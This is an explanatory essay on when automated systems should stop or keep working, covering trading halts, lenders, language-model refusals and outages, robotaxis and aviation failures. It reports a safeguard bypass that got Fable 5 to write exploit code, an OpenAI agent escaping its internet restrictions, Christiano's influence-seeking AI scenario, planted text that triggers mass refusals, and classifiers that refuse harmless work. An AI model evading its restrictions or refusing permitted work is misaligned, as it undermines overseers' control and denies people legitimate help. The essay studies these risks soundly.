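Stopping futures and shares together also takes coordination. The Chicago futures exchange doesn't subscribe to the data feed that carries the halt messages, so its staff waited for word on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute late. Around 4,400 contracts traded during the delay. The exchange has since arranged for its futures to reopen five minutes before shares do, so that the share market has a price to start from.

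### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both levels that day and again on 7 January, and the authorities suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January.

Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling brings it closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Treacy (2016), in *China's Seven-Minute Selling Frenzy Shows Circuit-Breaker Risks*, quotes a Bloomberg report from the first day in which a Hong Kong broker described investors rushing to get out after the first threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive the effect from a mathematical model of a market. In the model, prices swing more sharply as the market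 nears the threshold, which makes the halt more likely, and trading data support this prediction.

The spacing of China's thresholds probably made this worse. Once trading resumed at 5% down, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. In the United States, the first and second halts are six points apart, and the second also lasts only 15 minutes. After March 2020, the American exchanges considered lowering their first threshold to 5% but decided against it, citing earlier trouble with triggers set too low.

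Researchers disagree about how much the magnet effect mattered in China. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and encouraged speculation. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. Both results are weak evidence because there were only two days of halts to study. Individual investors also dominate the Chinese market, so a breaker with better-spaced thresholds might have worked poorly there too.

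### Lenders and home buyers in March 2020

The pandemic also led online lenders to withdraw. These companies use a statistical model to decide on small-business loans from credit scores and bank statements, without a loan officer who knows the borrower. *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, uses records from a platform that passes applications to dozens of such lenders. In early March 2020, applications rose sharply while lenders dropped off the platform, and an applicant's chance of an offer collapsed.

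The evidence suggests that these lenders withdrew mainly because they ran short of money. Most of them don't take deposits. They borrow against their existing loans or sell them to investors. If a lender has $100 million of loans and may borrow 85% of their value, it can borrow $85 million. When the loans lose a tenth of their value, the limit drops to $76.5 million, and a lender that had borrowed the full amount must repay $8.5 million before making new loans. In another version of the paper, Ben-David and colleagues report evidence for this explanation from data on individual lenders, and add that credit largely disappeared for borrowers of every quality. The withdrawal also resembles models abstaining all at once on unfamiliar input, since a bank statement from February was little help in assessing a restaurant that had closed in March.

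That last finding is consistent with a lender having no cash, but also with a manager rejecting every applicant because they no longer trust the model to tell good borrowers from bad ones. The evidence on individual lenders is more telling, as is the way they left, because quitting a platform is a decision about the whole business, whereas a model abstains one application at a time. The published version has a new title, *Models behaving badly* (2025), which puts more emphasis on the limits of lending by data alone. Lack of funding and distrust of the models may both have contributed, and even a lender with plenty of cash would have had good reason to stop if its model was useless.

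Companies that used pricing models to help them buy houses, including Opendoor, Zillow and Redfin, also suspended purchases within days of each other that month. Their managers announced the decisions while lockdowns were making it hard to inspect or resell houses. This is weak evidence about automated fallback, but it shows that people in charge of similar systems can all stop them in the same week. Homeowners could still sell through an estate agent, so the withdrawal probably did less harm than the loss of credit did to a business with wages due within days.

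### What regulators know about AI traders

Financial regulators worry that AI will make such withdrawals more common. If many firms trade with similar models, or buy them from the same few suppliers, the models could all sell or stop trading in response to the same signal, and any errors they share would affect many firms at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised this concern in April 2025. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, lists "market correlations" among the main weaknesses that AI could bring to the financial system, along with dependence on outside suppliers, cyberattacks and poor oversight of models.

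So far, the simultaneous withdrawal of AI traders and lenders is mostly a concern. In its October 2025 report to the G20, the FSB described regulators' monitoring as at an "early stage" and said that a lack of data makes correlations particularly hard to track, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's secretariat, notes in the presentation *AI and Financial Stability* that the spread of AI in finance is not yet transformational, though it could amplify existing weaknesses. The firmest evidence still comes from 2010, when similar fixed limits and the same falling prices were enough to make fairly simple programs withdraw together, so the mechanism does not depend on sophisticated models. This doesn't show that newer models are more alike than the old rules were, and nobody seems to have the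 data to check.

### One-sided and two-sided halts

Removing supply while demand continues can widen an imbalance in a way that halting both does not. In the flash crash, market makers left while stop-loss orders kept arriving, so successive orders met fewer and fewer buyers. In March 2020, the exchanges halted both buying and selling, so the imbalance could not grow during the halt. Grid operators similarly cut off customers after losing generators, so that demand falls along with supply.

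The same test can be applied to other automated services, but it has to include the needs and obligations that continue after the service stops. When Waymo suspended rides during the San Francisco blackout, it turned away new passengers, but the cars already out still needed help. The small businesses of March 2020 are a harder case, because halting both sides would have meant suspending their rent and wages as well as their loans.

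A two-sided halt also works only if the demand can wait. An investor loses little by selling fifteen minutes later, and may get a better price. A patient with a suspected stroke can't wait for the software that reads the scan to come back, so the hospital has to find another reader immediately.

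## Could language models and AI agents refuse or go offline together?

A hospital that loses one language model can switch to another, but the second may not help if it declines the same unfamiliar requests or runs on the same provider's servers during an outage. A provider or government may also withdraw a model on purpose. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, browse the web and send messages, share these weaknesses and may leave a task half done when the underlying model stops.

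Outages and withdrawals have already happened. The evidence on joint refusals is indirect, and some of it points the other way.

### Models that answer too readily

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer as asked. One example gives a dog's prescribed dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give her, without stating her weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about events after the model's training. A good response points out the problem. A separate language model judged whether each response did so, and it was right 88% of the time on a hand-labelled sample.

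The models often answered anyway. They abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made hardly any difference. Training a model to reason step by step, which improves its performance in mathematics, reduced abstention by 24% on average. Some models expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise finds that reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

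When the models did abstain, they were usually right to. This suggests that an unfamiliar emergency is more likely to produce many confident wrong answers than many refusals, which supports the earlier worry about many errors at once. But most of these models date from 2024, and a company can make a product more cautious than the underlying model. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Better abstention would also bring back the problem of simultaneous fallback, because if every model learns to recognize unfamiliar requests, they may all decline the same ones.

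### Shared mistakes and shared silence

Much of the research on whether separate models fail together concerns hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that employers who all adopt the same ranking algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. *Picking on the Same Person?* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examined whether shared data and models cause every employer to reject the same people.

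*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025), who also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Buying from two leading providers may therefore give less protection than a customer expects.

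They also simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Peng and Garg (2024), whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that shared algorithms can still benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more choice.

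These results measure shared mistakes and shared rejections, not shared abstention. A multiple-choice test has no option to decline, and a rejected applicant has received a decision. To see why shared abstention matters, suppose that five services each abstain on 10% of the requests people make in a crisis. The probability that all five decline the same request would be $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, if their abstentions were independent, but 10% if they all used one model in the same way.

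The real rate is probably somewhere between the two. Suppose a tenth of requests are hard for every model, so each service declines 80% of those and about 2% of the rest. Each service still declines about 10% of requests overall, but all five now decline the same request about 3.3% of the time.

| How the abstentions are related | Requests that all five decline | Out of 100,000 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
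| Independent | 0.001% | 1 |
| A tenth of requests are hard for every service | about 3.3% | about 3,300 |
| One model, used in the same way | 10% | 10,000 |

A customer who tested each service separately would get the same 10% in all three cases. The figures for shared mistakes make complete independence hard to believe, but we can't tell from them which of the other two rows is closer to the truth.

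### Refusals that have nothing to do with doubt

A model may also decline a request that it could answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, screens requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, than for any earlier model. At launch, it said that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average.

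That average may not hold in an emergency. A hospital under cyberattack may ask how a malicious program spreads, and a laboratory facing a new disease may ask how to grow the pathogen. Both requests resemble the ones the classifiers are meant to block. After a widespread attack or an outbreak, hundreds of organizations would send such requests in the same week. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless cybersecurity and life-science work can trigger a refusal.

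A wave of such refusals could also be hard to notice. According to *Refusals and fallback*, a page in Anthropic's technical documentation, the customer's software receives a refusal as a successful response with a label attached. A hospital monitoring system that counts only failed requests would therefore miss the refusals.

### A weaker model instead of a refusal

Anthropic can send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it. For Fable 5 this was usually Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model with less potential for misuse. In the terms used for cars and steering motors, this makes the service fail-degraded. Anthropic's own products switch models automatically by default and notify the user. Developers who build on Anthropic's models have to turn the feature on, and can name up to three models to try in order.

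Whether a weaker model's answer is better than none depends on who else can answer. In the earlier example with Chow's rule, the harm from an error was 100, and the harm from stopping a unit was 1 when no others had stopped and 21 when all had. If the weaker model is wrong 6% of the time, its expected harm is 6, so a refusal is better than its answer when a person can step in quickly but worse when nobody is free. This calculation covers only wrong answers. If a request might help an attacker, the provider also has to consider what even a weaker model could reveal.

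If the weaker fallback model is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance for that model, the refusal stands. Anthropic warns developers to plan for the number of refusals they expect. Suppose a group of hospitals sends 1,000 requests a minute and may send up to 100 a minute to the fallback model. Normally 3% are refused, and the fallback model can take all 30. If an emergency doubles the requests and raises the refusal rate to 20%, 400 requests a minute would need the fallback model, and 300 of them would go unanswered.

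Only a classifier's refusal triggers the feature. If the first model is overloaded or its server fails, the customer gets the error. Some refusals also have no fallback, including refusals of requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning.

Users need to know when a fallback has happened so that, for example, a doctor can check a weaker model's answer more carefully. Anthropic initially hid a Fable 5 safeguard that limited help with developing advanced AI models. After complaints, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

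### When a provider goes down

At about 6:55 PM Eastern time on Friday 25 September 2026, users began to report that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, had stopped working. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI down* reports that many saw a message saying their API key, the password a program uses to reach the model, was incorrect. OpenAI said it was working on the errors in Codex. It isn't known how many organizations lost service or what they used instead.

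The misleading message may have made the outage harder to work around. Programmers commonly write software to retry or switch to another provider after an overload or a server fault. They tend to treat a rejected key as their own mistake, which retrying won't fix. A backup that responds only to server faults would have stayed idle that evening.

Customers who do switch can overload the next provider. If a company that handles half of all requests fails and its customers move to the others, the load on the others doubles. Something like this may have happened on the morning of 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the search service Perplexity all had outages. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overwhelmed the other two, but this was a guess based on the timing.

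### When someone withdraws the model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

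Most of them had an alternative, because all other Claude models kept running. am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, an Estonian report based on Bleeping Computer, says that new conversations went to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, while conversations already under way on Fable 5 ended with an error. Programs that requested Fable 5 by name got no answers until their developers chose another model. A British minister said the suspension had affected customers in both the United States and Britain.

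Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later. The disruption might have been worse if the model had been available for more than three days, because few organizations could have reorganized their work around it in that time. Mythos 5 had gone to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, apparently including infrastructure providers. The government approved its return to some US organizations on 26 June, so these partners spent two weeks without a tool they had received to protect important systems. Anthropic does not say what they used in the meantime.

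The reason for the order also suggests how several providers could lose their models at once. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then found that every model it tested could write the same code, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A government that applied the same standard to every company might have taken all these models offline on the same evening. The comparison comes from Anthropic, which was defending its own product. It also reports that US government researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The classifier it added before the relaunch blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless programming requests than before.

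OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was the company's own decision. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped that run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's report, according to which OpenAI then decided to pause training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it operate other software. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

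As literally described, the pause could have stopped every agent that customers had built on those models, but it may have applied only inside the company. After an earlier incident in July, OpenAI had paused some use of its frontier models in its research clusters, and the September report concerns the same kind of work. It isn't known whether any customers lost service, what those affected used instead, or when the pause ended. The ChatGPT outage came at about the same time, but the news report doesn't connect it to the pause.

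### How much do critical services depend on these models?

Hospitals, emergency call centres and utilities already use language models, but many known uses are in supporting work. Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, announced in 2024 that doctors at its 40 hospitals could use Abridge, a program that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. The startup Aurelian sells a voice assistant that answers non-emergency calls for 911 centres. PG&E, the utility whose substation fire blacked out San Francisco, has introduced a language model to search documents at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

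If these tools fail, doctors type their notes, dispatchers answer more calls and engineers search the files themselves. The work slows down, but nobody loses a service that only the model could provide. This may change gradually, without anyone deciding it should. If a call centre leaves posts unfilled because software takes a third of its calls, an outage raises the load on the remaining staff by half. Counting the centres that use such software wouldn't measure their dependence on it, which also varies with how many staff are left and whether they have practised working without the software.

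Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI usually has a limited role during a crisis in critical infrastructure because it struggles with events unlike its training data. They would let software balance a power grid within milliseconds but require a person to approve high-consequence decisions, such as how to restore service. These approvals would keep people in practice, but they would all be needed at once, creating a queue like the one Waymo's cars joined at the dark traffic lights.

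An older type of medical software shows how an emergency can make staff switch off a model. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a widely used program from the software company Epic that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the decision to false alarms after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts* (Wong et al., 2021) found that the program's daily alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

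The pandemic was therefore a common trigger that disturbed one company's model in many hospitals at about the same time. But the model raised too many alarms rather than abstaining, and people at one hospital chose to stop it. Stopping it probably lost little, because Wong and colleagues found in a separate study that the model had missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at the same hospital before the pandemic. The choice would have been harder for a hospital that relied on a better model and had fewer nurses checking patients because of it.

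Anthropic, Business Standard and Hindustan Times describe no harm to a hospital, emergency call centre or utility from the Fable 5 suspension, OpenAI's pause or the September outage. So far, mass abstention by language models is a plausible but undemonstrated danger to critical services. Smaller harms could easily go unreported, since a delayed medical note or a longer wait on the phone doesn't look like an AI failure.

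### Measuring the risk

A direct test of whether models refuse together would use requests that staff could realistically make in a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack. Experts would confirm beforehand that each request has a safe and useful answer. AbstentionBench isn't suitable in its current form because it mainly scores models on questions where all of them should abstain, so joint abstention counts as success.

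Researchers would then send the requests to the services that hospitals and call centres actually buy, with their usual instructions and classifiers in place. For each request they would record whether the service answered correctly, answered wrongly, declined, switched to a weaker model or returned an error. If $A_i$ means that service $i$ abstains, the figure of interest for five services is

$$R = \frac{P(A_1 \cap A_2 \cap A_3 \cap A_4 \cap A_5)}{P(A_1)\,P(A_2)\,P(A_3)\,P(A_4)\,P(A_5)}.$$

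$R$ is 1 if the services abstain independently. In the earlier example, it is about 3,300 if a tenth of the requests are hard for every service, and 10,000 if all five use one model in the same way. Comparison with a matched set of everyday requests would show whether a crisis raises $R$ or only raises each service's abstention rate. The researchers should report wrong answers in the same way, because a service can lower its abstention rate by guessing.

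The test should also run at emergency volumes, since a fallback that works for 30 requests a minute may fail at 400. The test would still miss outages and withdrawals. For those, someone would have to record which model and which data centre each critical service relies on, including services bought through resellers, because products with different names may all send their requests to the same model.

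Providers could supply part of the evidence from their own records. Anthropic already labels most refusals with a category such as cybersecurity or biology. If providers published hourly counts of refusals for hospitals and utilities, researchers could see whether refusals rose across many organizations during a real cyberattack or outbreak, and whether different providers' models began refusing in the same hours.

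## When is stopping still better than carrying on?

When a language model declines a question, someone else can still answer it. If the model gives a wrong answer instead, a nurse may act on it before anyone checks. The case for fail-safe defaults starts from the fact that people can usually end an unnecessary stop but often can't undo a wrong action.

The case for stopping also depends on how poorly a system may estimate its own chance of error. Chow's rule needs this probability, which is hard to know in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a car's software estimates a 2% chance of a serious error. If an error does 100 units of harm and a stop does 5, the car should stop only when the chance of error exceeds 5%, so it should drive on. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the scene is unlike the training data, and that the car errs 40% of the time in such scenes. The overall probability is $0.9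 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 5.8\%$, so the car should stop. A designer who can't rule out such scenes should make the car stop sooner than its confidence score alone would justify.

The best-documented examples of harm from carrying on come from disaster investigations. They show how bad the harm can be, but not how often it happens.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital began using new software to send its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched it on. A counter had once stopped the old function from sending more orders when a customer's order was complete, but programmers had moved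 the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept buying and selling.

In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the software ran.

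Knight had no procedure for halting the software when it malfunctioned, so staff searched for the fault while the software kept sending orders. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which triggered the old function there too. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic control enforced it. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

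Halting this software automatically would have done the market little harm, because it normally handled about 1% of trading in American shares and other brokers could have taken over the orders. In the flash crash of 2010, by contrast, many firms withdrew at the same time and too few buyers remained.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft can't stop in midair, but some of its functions can. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. According to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, false data from a single sensor on each aircraft made MCAS force it into repeated dives until the pilots could not recover. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* gives the death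 toll on board as 346.

The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that the sensor's calibration was off by 21 degrees. That crew stopped MCAS from moving the nose by switching off the motorised trim it used. They could still fly the aircraft without MCAS and landed at their destination, though they did not report the fault.

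Indonesian investigators listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor among the factors that contributed to the crash, as Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* explains. The aircraft had two of these sensors, so Boeing could have made MCAS compare them and switch itself off when they disagreed. Boeing instead relied on the pilots to stop MCAS, and the House Transportation Committee found that the company had made faulty assumptions about how quickly they would respond. An aircraft that has to keep flying may therefore need some systems that switch themselves off, provided the pilots can manage without them.

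### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Even after a car has stopped, it may be wrong to move it to a better place. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact and the car began to pull over, dragging the woman 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

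Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that three errors kept the car from making an emergency stop. It failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

It is usually better for a car to leave the traffic lane before stopping, and Smith's floor would normally require this unless the car can no longer sense its surroundings. The Cruise car does not fit this exception neatly, because it had enough information to plan a manoeuvre, but the information was wrong. A simple remedy is to keep a car where it is after any collision with a person until a staff member has checked the camera images. This blocks a lane for a few minutes after a single crash, but in an earthquake, when debris might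 hit hundreds of cars, it could create another queue for remote assistance.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, it did so partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging, so the suspension was not simply a judgement on the manoeuvre.

### Waymo's floods and construction zones

Waymo's cars stopped too readily in the blackout of December 2025, but in 2026 some of them drove on when they should have stopped. On 20 April an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told the US road safety regulator that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but drove on at reduced speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that no one was hurt.

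The car's response was fail-degraded. Slowing down is sensible in fog because it leaves more time to react, but it helps much less in deep water, where even a slow car can lose control. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, barred them from operating where and when a fast road was likely to flood. This did not fully solve the problem. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo later paused its service in Atlanta after a car drove into another flooded street.

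The freeway incidents involved more cars at once. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo blames software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Cars in Phoenix had made a similar mistake six times in April, including five times on one day. Shared errors like these strengthen the case for stopping the whole fleet.

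Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software on the 3,871 affected vehicles, and began returning them on 25 June. On 5 November three more cars drove into a construction zone (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

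The ban looks reasonable, although Waymo points out that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A car that enters a work zone at speed can kill someone on foot, and the June update did not prevent a repeat. The ban is also limited, since robotaxis still run on city streets and human drivers can take passengers on the freeway. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work, and the company is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

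Pressure to keep cars moving may cause errors. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because some cars that had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo also mentions features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which may partly explain the error. If Waymo changes its cars to obstruct fewer fire engines, it will have to check that they don't also move off too soon.

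### Stopping before the emergency

A fleet can avoid part of this dilemma by stopping early. When Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during the storm of 18 November 2026, rain had already flooded some streets. According to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026), Mayor Lurie counted at least five immobilised Waymo cars, three more than in the first reports. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane.

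Before the next storm, Waymo stopped its service at 4 AM on Monday 23 November. The company said it wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*. When heavy rain hit Los Angeles on 1 December, Waymo parked its cars there, and Serve Robotics kept its hundreds of delivery robots off the pavements. The precautions were not limited to robots, as DoorDash also suspended deliveries in parts of the city.

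Both robot fleets were therefore out of service in the same storm, but this simultaneous fallback was much milder because the parked robots were out of the way and other people could still provide transport. The Los Angeles Times' *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026) reports that Uber offered free rides of up to $40 to and from designated shelters. If robotaxis had replaced most of the city's drivers, parking them all could have left people without a way to reach a shelter. Stopping early also requires a forecast, which is usually available for storms but not for earthquakes.

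### Christiano's cascade of wrong actions

The cases so far involve one company or one product, but *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, imagines a failure that spreads through a society dependent on automation. A local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, puts a few automated systems in situations unlike those they were trained on, and they act badly. Their actions enlarge the disturbance and push more systems into unfamiliar situations, where they fail too. Frightened people make further mistakes. Eventually the failures may become too widespread for people to regain control.

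Mass abstention could interrupt this process, because a system that stops no longer adds bad actions for others to react to. But a stop can also disturb other systems, as the power grid shows. Suppose that each wrong action causes $r_w$ further failures on average, each stop causes $r_s$, and a share $p$ of the affected systems stop. The average number of further failures is then

$$r = (1-p)\,r_w + p\,r_s.$$

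With invented values of 1.5 for $r_w$ and 0.4 for $r_s$, $r$ falls below 1 and the cascade dies out once more than about 45% of the affected systems stop. The others can keep working, which matters if some run hospitals or water supplies. If $r_s$ is 1 or more, as it seems to have been during the Iberian blackout, stopping cannot end the cascade.

Christiano's scenario is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured these rates across a whole economy. He also worries that training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while this serves them. Such systems might stop cooperating in a crisis, so voluntary abstention would not be enough, and the power to halt them would have to lie elsewhere. The OpenAI agent that got around its internet restrictions in September 2026 is one reason to keep a way of halting agents that doesn't rely on their judgement.

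### When someone triggers the stop on purpose

An emergency stop that is easy to trigger can be abused. Polish trains have a "radio-stop", a short series of tones that makes every train within range brake. In August 2023 someone sent the tones when there was no emergency and halted about 20 trains in the north-west of the country. The system used an unencrypted radio channel and did not check who was sending, so the attacker needed only cheap equipment. The trains stopped safely, and service resumed within hours.

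In San Francisco that summer, activists who opposed robotaxis found that placing a traffic cone on a car's bonnet immobilised it in the street until someone removed the cone. Stopping a whole fleet this way is hard because each car takes one cone and one person. The Polish method is more worrying because a single transmission stopped many trains.

Chow's rule doesn't account for this danger because it assumes the trigger is random. An attacker can trigger a stop when it would do the most harm, such as during an evacuation, and do so again after each restart. Language models may have a similar weakness. Someone could plant text about weapons in a shared document so that every model asked to summarize it refuses.

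Removing the stop would be a poor answer. A robotaxi that drove on with an unknown object on its bonnet might one day do the same with a person there. The radio-stop lets railway staff prevent a collision within seconds. Checking the sender's identity would keep out most impostors, but it could also block a genuine warning if the equipment failed. For an attack that only causes delay, as in Poland, a quick restart may be worth more than a stricter check. The stricter check is easier to justify if the false stop could itself kill people.

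### Conditions for choosing

The earlier example of a fleet in an emergency can also include a reduced service, in which units drive slowly. Each unit has a 10% chance of error and an error causes a loss of 100, so carrying on has an expected loss of 10 per unit. Stopping one more unit causes a total loss of $1+40q$ across everyone, where $q$ is the share already stopped. Suppose driving slowly lowers the chance of error to 4% and halves the harm from each error, but adds a delay that counts as a loss of 1. The reduced service then has an expected loss of $0.04 \times 50 + 1 = 3$ per unit.

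Units should stop until the next stop would do more harm than the less harmful of the two alternatives. With a good reduced service, this happens when $1+40q = 3$, which means 5% of units have stopped. The table compares this with cases in which errors are ten times as harmful or the reduced service is no safer than the normal one.

| Situation | Cost of carrying on | Cost of reduced service | Share that should stop |
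| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced service is much safer | 10 | 3 | 5% |
| The same, but errors are ten times as harmful | 100 | 21 | 50% |
| Reduced service is no safer | 10 | 11 | 22.5% |
| The same, but errors are ten times as harmful | 100 | 101 | 100% |

The example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why a single rule for all automation would be a mistake. When errors are mild, a good reduced mode lets most of the fleet keep working. When errors are severe and the reduced mode is no safer, stopping the whole fleet can be right even though each stop makes the others more harmful. Cars facing deep water are close to this case, since slowing down does little to make the crossing safe.

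How much harm an error does depends on how fast the harm grows and how soon someone can intervene. Knight Capital lost an average of $10 million a minute, so a halt after one minute might have saved most of the money. If a system makes one questionable decision a day and a person can reverse it the next morning, there is much less reason to stop automatically. Stopping can also cause irreversible harm, as when a stroke patient waits for a scan, and designers should count that harm in the same way.

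The calculation also assumes that the first stop is nearly harmless. On a freeway without a shoulder, even the first stopped car may cause a serious crash. If the harm from stopping is 30 and the harm from driving slowly is 21, the car should continue slowly to the next exit.

A car usually can't compare the risks of stopping and carrying on during an emergency, so its designers have to decide beforehand how it should respond to each kind of uncertainty. It should stay put by default if a person may be under it or if the water ahead is of unknown depth. The case for waiting indefinitely is much weaker at a dark traffic light, which the software can recognize and cross slowly, especially once the queue for remote staff is long.

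## Can critical automation be built to keep working instead?

Airliners have been able to land themselves in fog since the 1960s. In the last seconds the pilots may barely see the runway, so an autopilot that switched itself off after a fault would leave them little time to take over. Designers therefore fit enough spare equipment to finish the landing. If a fault occurs above a set height, often 100 or 200 feet, the crew can abandon the approach and climb away. Below that height, the remaining equipment lands the aircraft. The rest of the landing takes only 10 or 20 seconds, so a second, unrelated fault in that time is very unlikely.

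### Spare channels and reduced modes

A channel is a chain of sensors, computers and motors that can do the job alone. A system with two channels can detect a difference between their outputs, but the difference doesn't show which channel is wrong, so the system can only stop.

Designers can get around this in two ways. They can make each channel check itself and go silent when it finds a fault, which leaves the other in control. *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) describes two "fail-silent" channels that together can form one fail-operational unit. They can also add a third channel and have the system follow any two that agree. Landing systems use both methods. Some airliners carry three autopilots, and others carry two, each with a pair of computers that check each other.

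Spare channels help only if one event can't disable them all, so each needs its own power supply and communication links. Copies of the same program share its bugs and will produce the same wrong answers, but a backup that works differently, perhaps with other software or none, protects against such design mistakes.

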